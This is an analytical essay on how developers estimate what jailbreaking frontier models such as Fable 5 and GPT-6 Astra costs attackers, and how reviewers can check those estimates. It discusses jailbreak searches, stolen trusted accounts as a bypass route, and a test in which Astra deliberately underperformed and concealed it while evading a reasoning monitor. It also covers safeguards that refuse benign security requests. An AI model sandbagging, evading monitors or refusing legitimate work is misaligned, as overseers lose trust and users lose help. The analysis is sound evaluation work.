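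The same logic will apply to future jailbreaks of Fable 5. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* reports Anthropic's prediction that other companies could release models of this class, with fewer protections, within six to twelve months. If they do, a jailbreak of Fable 5 would get a lower score because attackers could get the same help elsewhere, even though the danger from AI-assisted hacking would probably have grown.

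CNAS proposes a similar scheme, with axes for universality, depth, what the jailbreak unlocks, and how widely it can spread. Depth distinguishes a jailbreak that works for one answer from one that works through a long agent task. AISI's first result was of the first kind, and it was still attempting the second when Fable 5 came out. Anthropic's scale has no separate axis for depth. CNAS would also have CAISI and the National Security Agency run the assessment. A developer has a commercial reason to score capability gain low, so an outside assessor seems important for that axis in particular.

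### What the score leaves out

A developer can sometimes estimate how much money a jailbreak at a given severity level would save an attacker, though the level itself is not a price. In a test of writing exploits for Firefox with safeguards off, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of runs and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. An attacker would therefore need an average of 1.1 runs per exploit with Mythos 5 and 11.4 with Opus 4.8. At an assumed $85 a run for both, unlocking Fable 5's full ability would save about $870 per exploit. A jailbreak that cost $10,000 to develop, as Trajectory Labs' might have, would pay for itself after 12 exploits, if it worked that many times.

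The scale separates breadth from capability gain because a technique that works on only one flaw would lose the attacker money, while one that works on dozens would be a good investment. The calculation assumes that evading Opus 4.8's own safeguards costs nothing. It also covers only exploits that Opus 4.8 can sometimes write. Where Opus 4.8 always fails, the alternative is a human expert, and the technique could save the attacker far more.

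The scale omits what an attacker pays for computation, which hardly matters when a successful run costs a few hundred dollars. A more serious omission is the attacker's expected loss from being caught. A jailbreak that reliably gets its user banned within an hour would receive the same score as one that nobody notices, even though Anthropic relies on monitoring to limit the damage from jailbreaks it fails to prevent. The axes also don't measure how many attackers there are or how well their targets can defend themselves, so a developer can't estimate expected damage from a CJS level alone.

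The score also leaves out the harm to legitimate users. SC Media reports that, before the suspension, a security researcher at IBM complained that Fable 5 rejected anything remotely related to hacking, including a request to read a blog post. After the model's return, Moussouris argued that oversensitive safeguards hold back defenders while attackers carry on. If blocked defenders leave more flaws unfixed, stricter safeguards could make some attacks cheaper overall, even while raising the cost of getting help from Fable 5.

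### Revising the estimate after release

A developer can keep counting testing hours after release and adjust the estimate. Suppose participants in a bounty spend a total of 1,500 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. The lower bound on the average time to find one rises to 1,500 / 3 = 500 hours. If a participant then finds one, the divisor rises from 3 to about 4.74, and the bound drops to about 316 hours.

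That revision is fairly small, but it covers only the cost of finding another jailbreak, not of reusing the first. A safety case therefore has to track both how hard jailbreaks are to find and whether a working one is circulating now.

Changes to the safeguards make it harder to count the hours of testing. Anthropic's new classifier added blocks, so most of the earlier testing probably still applies. But the company also plans to reduce false alarms, and each time it loosens the safeguards it could reopen a route that testers had found closed. Hours spent testing the stricter version would then be weak evidence about the looser one.

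Anthropic set up several sources of new evidence. AISI was still testing when Fable 5 launched, and the private bounty continued with paid testers. When the model returned, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a site for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible jailbreaks. Anthropic also keeps customers' data for 30 days, so it can check whether anyone used a newly reported method within that period, but not earlier.

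The developer's speed in fixing a jailbreak matters as much as its speed in hearing of one. Anthropic announced its fix for the Amazon technique 18 days after the government's order, within the one-month deadline in Clymer and colleagues' simulated case. But nobody could attack Fable 5 during those 18 days because it was offline. If the model had stayed available, 18 days would have been far too long to stop attacks that take only hours.

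For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as it has confirmed the severity, and it is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. But the severity of the Amazon finding was still in dispute two weeks after the order, so a developer should measure its response time from the first credible report rather than from confirmation. Anthropic's example of the most severe class is also a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks, so a safety case needs a trigger that comes before such an attack begins.

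CNAS lists four responses, from weakest to strongest: fixing the jailbreak, correcting the safeguards more broadly, limiting access to people with a verified identity, and cutting off the public. In June the government's order led straight to cutting off the public. A developer and the government could instead agree on the steps before release. For instance, the developer could limit cyber-related requests to verified users within hours of a report that might be CJS-3, and suspend access after a confirmed CJS-4 until a fix passed an outside test. The agreement would also require a shared version of the scale, and in late November 2026 Anthropic was still presenting its own version as an early draft.

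## What developers publish and how to check it

Anthropic explained how it estimated its 1,000 hours of testing, so outsiders could question the figure. Readers can't recalculate most other claims about the time or money an attacker would need, because developers tend to publish a conclusion without the numbers behind it.

### Two system cards

GPT-6 Astra is the closest comparison with Fable 5. OpenAI released it in September 2026 as its first model at the Critical level of cyber capability, so the case for release depended on safeguards, as it did for Fable 5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers mostly the same topics as Anthropic's card but measures effort in different units.

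| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking ability | Working Firefox exploits in 88.4% of runs (as Mythos 5) | 86 of 226 FrontierCyber challenges |
| Search for jailbreaks | About 1,000 hours by people | About 200,000 GPU-hours by programs, a partial count |
| Outside testers | Bounty participants, AISI and two companies | Four private red-teaming organisations |
| Pay | Private bounty moved to hourly pay | Terms not given |
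| Jailbreaks found | No universal one, several narrow ones | Some by OpenAI's own searches, none by the outside teams that met its severity criteria |
| Stated uncertainty | Hours estimated from attempts | Capability results are a lower bound, and refusal rates have 95% intervals |

The 200,000 GPU-hours are hard to convert into an attacker's cost. OpenAI measures them in A100s, an older AI chip, and counts only the computation used by the model under attack. If one H100 does the work of three A100s and costs $4.50 an hour, roughly what Wei and colleagues paid, the total is about $300,000. OpenAI's searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with writing exploits, and the company then added countermeasures. It doesn't say how many jailbreaks it found, or how many came from the 200,000 hours. Ten jailbreaks would cost $30,000 each, the whole budget of Clymer and colleagues' novice, while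 a hundred would cost $3,000 each.

An attacker's price would differ from both. OpenAI's programs could read the model's chain of thought and the internal safeguard policies, which makes the search easier. A real attacker could see neither and would also have to pay for the attacking models.

OpenAI does not report how many hours the four outside teams worked. If each team worked 40 hours without a find, the rule of three supports an average of at least 53 hours per find. If each worked 1,000 hours, the bound is about 1,330 hours, or eight months of full-time work. The teams probably worked faster than a stranger would, because they had tested earlier OpenAI models and could see which layer of the safeguards had blocked them.

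OpenAI is also vague about who the attacker is. For hacking, it considered three disasters: an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, an attack on critical infrastructure, and a break-in to the international financial system that costs billions. For each, it assessed whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort an attack takes, for both well-resourced groups and smaller ones. The card includes neither the results of these assessments nor a budget for either kind of group. OpenAI is clearer about the attackers in biology, where its High level concerns novices who want to make a known threat and its Critical level includes experts who want to make a new one. Anthropic draws a similar line between known and new weapons.

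Other developers' evidence is harder to compare. Google DeepMind gives the cost of each phase of an attack for a specialist working without AI, but it reports Gemini's results as success rates and thresholds rather than costs. Meta doesn't specify an attacker in its threshold for a network takeover, so a reviewer has no attacker's budget to compare a cost with. An outside organization, FAR.AI, reported the price of jailbreaking xAI's Grok 4.5.

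The evidence for GPT-6 Astra doesn't automatically apply to its successor. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes OpenAI's new system card as reporting "regressions in jailbreak resistance", after which the company adjusted what the models refuse. By thezvi's reading, Irregular's tests found no improvement in hacking over GPT-6 Astra. Yet AISI's median cost for taking over its hardened network fell by more than half between the two models, so a reviewer who looked only at success rates could have missed the drop.

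### From dollars to ratios

Developers have published costs before. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the average cost of a trial on the CyberGym benchmark, which readers can use to work out the expected cost per success. An update to OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 directly gave the cost per success on Irregular's challenges.

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra gives the cost only as a ratio. Irregular estimated that the computing cost per successful solution was about a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's, assuming the same price per token for both models. The card doesn't give Sol's cost in dollars, so readers can't work out Astra's from the card alone.

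The ratio is also ambiguous, because Irregular's own account compares successful runs and leaves out failures. On its long attack scenarios, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. If failed runs became cheaper in the same proportion as successful ones, the expected cost per success on a task with those rates would fall to

*1/3 × 27/59 ≈ 0.15*

of the earlier model's. If the ratio already includes failures, the cost falls only to 0.33. An attack that cost $900 with GPT-5.6 Sol would cost about $137 in the first case and $300 in the second.

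The card's SRE-Bench result is more useful. The benchmark tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. With four attempts at each challenge, Astra solved 99.2% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 68.7%. Astra used about a quarter as many output tokens, counting all four attempts, including failed ones. It therefore used about 17% as many tokens per solved challenge as GPT-5.6 Sol (0.25 × 68.7 / 99.2).

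With token counts and a price list, a reader can also tell how much of a drop in cost comes from a better model and how much from lower prices. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists GPT-6.2 Astra's prices per million tokens as $8 for input, 40 cents for cached input (text the model has recently read) and $40 for output. The input and output prices are 20% lower than GPT-6 Astra's and the cached input price is 60% lower, which implies old prices of $10 for input, $1 for cached input and $50 for output.

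GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardened network cost $168, an average of $2.30 per million tokens. At these prices, the average can be that low only if at least three-quarters of the tokens were cached. The same tokens would have cost about $240 at the old prices. GPT-6 Astra's median run cost $429, so about $70 of the $261 fall came from lower prices and about $190 from using fewer tokens or cheaper kinds of token. This split is approximate because AISI published medians, but it suggests that most of the saving would remain if OpenAI returned to its old prices.

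### Why a refusal rate is not a cost

Two days before Astra's release, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence that OpenAI improved one layer of its safeguards, but it isn't evidence that an attack has become expensive.

If every attempt has the same independent chance of getting through, an attacker would need an average of 2.4 attempts (1/0.41) against GPT-5.6 Sol and about 12 (1/0.085) against Astra. At two cents a query, the average cost would rise from 5 cents to 24 cents. OpenAI's 95% interval for Astra, 88.4% to 94.4%, corresponds to 9 to 18 attempts. The chance that Astra refuses every attempt is 41% after ten attempts and about 1% after fifty.

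Real attempts are not independent, though. The prompts that worked may have shared a method, so an attacker might need one attempt or fail a thousand times, depending on whether they know that method.

The gap between the two models is probably also larger than it would be on ordinary attacks. OpenAI's attacking programs wrote the prompts to get past earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly. Half of the prompts came from a program that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, which makes Astra's own score more credible. These details are in the system card but not in the earlier announcement.

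The 91.5% figure could also make Astra look easier to misuse than it is. OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers and other safeguards that protect the released model, and these might have blocked prompts that the model itself didn't refuse.

OpenAI's second jailbreak test comes closer to measuring cost. Attacking programs converse with the model and adapt to its answers. The model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of *n* attempts, and OpenAI plots the pass rate against *n*. A reader who knew the price and duration of an attempt could turn this plot into something like an evasion cost curve, though only for the model without its production safeguards.

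No jailbreak test covers an attacker who obtains a less restricted account. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme gives vetted defenders a version of Astra that refuses less. On requests for proof-of-concept exploits, which show that a flaw is real, standard Astra completed 2.4% and the Daybreak version 92%. A stolen Daybreak account could be worth more to some attackers than a jailbreak. However, even the Daybreak version fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a broader test of advanced hacking. OpenAI lists compromised trusted accounts as a threat and requires individual members to turn on extra account security, but it doesn't publish an estimate of what such an account would cost an attacker.

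### How the evidence reaches a release decision

OpenAI's framework uses capability tests to set a model's risk level, which determines the safeguards it needs. A model is Critical for hacking if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a goal. Neither definition mentions cost, so a model can qualify whether each exploit costs $100 or $1 million to produce. Cost matters mainly at the next stage, when OpenAI decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

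OpenAI wrote an internal Safeguards Report for Astra. Its Safety Advisory Group used the report to make a recommendation, and the company's leadership then decided that the safeguards were sufficient for release. The process led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and to limit advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first. But the public standard for jailbreaks is only that finding a universal one should take "considerable time and effort". Outsiders can't check this claim about attacker effort without a number.

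Other companies' policies have a similar structure. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that all three policies it examined included tests meant to bring out a model's full capabilities and conditions for halting development or deployment if protections were inadequate. The companies differ in who decides. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), Anthropic takes high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, while Google DeepMind's internal safety councils review the response when a model reaches an alert threshold.

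In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the developer's elicitation matches the resources of real attackers. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would get 54%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Without such a limit, a cost estimate can't show that a risk is acceptable.

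The grades measure written commitments, so a company may test more or less than its score suggests. They still help reviewers, who need to know what a company promised before it saw the results. The graders recommend pairing each capability threshold with a threshold for safeguards. For example, a company could commit that if a model can take over a hardened network for less than $1,000, skilled testers must need at least 300 hours to find a universal jailbreak.

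The law may discourage such precision. California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates the framework it wrote for itself, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. It is much easier to show that a company broke a promise of 300 hours than a promise of "considerable effort", so a cautious lawyer would probably recommend the vaguer wording unless regulators also require numbers.

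In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case before a frontier training run could continue. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases into its own process. It also reports that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. OpenAI says these requirements slow its releases.

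So far, the emphasis seems to be on models that act without permission rather than on people who misuse them. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). A safety case for a training run would need a different cost estimate than a safety case for a release. Outsiders can't send requests to a model in training, so an attacker would have to defeat the company's security by stealing the weights or working with an insider, and the estimate would have to measure what that costs. OpenAI now encrypts saved copies of Astra and restricts access to them, but it hasn't published an estimate of what it would cost to steal them.

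### What to keep private

Developers have good reasons to withhold some of their evidence. It is dangerous to publish a working jailbreak or a detailed account of how the safeguards reach a decision. OpenAI's public card summarizes its Safeguards Report, which the company keeps private partly because attackers could use it. OpenAI also withholds the names of the products in which Astra found previously unknown flaws, since their makers may not have fixed them yet. Developers also have commercial secrets to protect, such as how a classifier works or how much computation it uses.

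These reasons apply much less to the numbers a reviewer needs. An attacker learns little from the fact that 30 testers worked 900 hours and that the fastest took 60 hours. A figure for each type of harm is more sensitive, because it could show attackers where the defenses are weakest. But attackers can find weak spots by trying, and FAR.AI already publishes prices by domain. A developer could publish a low figure after fixing the weakness, or give a range such as 50 to 100 hours. Keeping a low figure secret indefinitely would mainly protect the developer from criticism.

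A developer can share material that has to stay private with outsiders who are able to check it. OpenAI shared its detailed biological scenarios with selected outside experts and gave the biosecurity group SecureBio versions of Astra with fewer restrictions. Government institutes can check more thoroughly, because they can combine confidential reports with their own tests and compare several companies.

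Even with access, an outside tester may not be able to check a model thoroughly. When AISI examined how well monitors could follow Astra's reasoning, it had limited time and didn't complete its tests of the model as an agent. On long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing. A reviewer therefore needs to know what the tester had time and permission to do, as well as what it concluded.

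Independence is another problem. OpenAI's four private teams have worked with the company over several releases. That experience makes them better at finding weaknesses, but a team that depends on repeat business may hesitate to write a damaging report. A publicly funded institute has less to lose financially but may still need the company's cooperation to get early access.

An audit could at least verify whether a published number is accurate. The auditor would see every attempt, the hours each tester worked, and the rules for counting a success, and would confirm the total without publishing the attempts. Financial audits are similar, since investors see the accounts but not every invoice. There was little sign of such checks even inside companies in the December 2025 grading, where seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors.

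California requires large developers to publish their frameworks, and companies that sign the EU's code of practice must submit theirs to the EU's AI Office. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices meet both sets of rules. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its framework could still approve a badly designed test. The auditor would also need to judge whether the evidence supports the claim about attackers, which takes expertise in hacking or biology as well as in auditing.

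Even without an audit, a change log lets reviewers see when a result changed. OpenAI's log lists each revision to the Astra card, including a correction to a misconfigured health test. Developers could also log revisions to cost figures whenever they change prices, safeguards or scaffolds.

### A reviewer's checklist

The ten questions below cover the errors most likely to distort an estimate of attacker cost. The last column applies the questions to the GPT-6 Astra card.

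| Question | Error it would reveal | GPT-6 Astra card |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the attacker, in money, skill and time? | The developer compares the cost with the wrong budget | Names well-resourced and smaller groups, without budgets |
| Did testers remove refusals and allow long runs? | A refusal or a short run passes for inability | Mostly yes: biology scores allow for refusals, and one hacking test ran for 41 hours |
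| Could the model have held back? | Deliberate failure passes for inability | Yes: OpenAI says it probably couldn't detect this reliably |
| Does the cost per success include failed runs? | The attack looks too cheap | Unclear |
| Which token prices apply, and on what date? | A price change passes for a change in ability | Assumes equal prices for both models and gives no dollar figure |
| What counted as a jailbreak? | Useful but narrow jailbreaks go uncounted | Gives the type of test but not the pass mark |
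| How long did testers search, and how long did the fastest take? | A brief search passes for strong safeguards | GPU-hours for part of the automated search, no hours for outside teams |
| Did testers attack the safeguards that users face? | The estimate describes a different product | Yes for red-teaming, no for the 91.5% refusal rate |
| Does the attacker have a cheaper route? | The safeguards seem to add more cost than they do | Lists compromised trusted accounts but doesn't price them |
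| What result would have stopped the release? | The developer sets the standard after seeing the results | No published number |

The card is most informative on the second question. In the 41-hour test, Astra worked with up to 64 subagents (copies of the model that share the work) to find and exploit unknown flaws in a web browser. It succeeded after 29 hours against a version that lacked some protections, then took another 12 to adapt the exploit to the official release. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas, so an attacker who steered the model might have been faster. OpenAI doesn't say how many tokens the test used, so the cost of a working browser exploit, probably the most relevant price in the evaluation, remains unknown.

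Because of the third question, any failure by the model provides only limited reassurance. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide the fact. A monitor that read its chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. This matters most in biology, where OpenAI relies on low scores to conclude that Astra has not reached the Critical level.

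OpenAI could fill the largest gaps by publishing the dollar cost of the browser exploit, the number of jailbreaks its automated search found, and the hours the outside teams worked. An attacker could not learn from these figures how to get past the safeguards.
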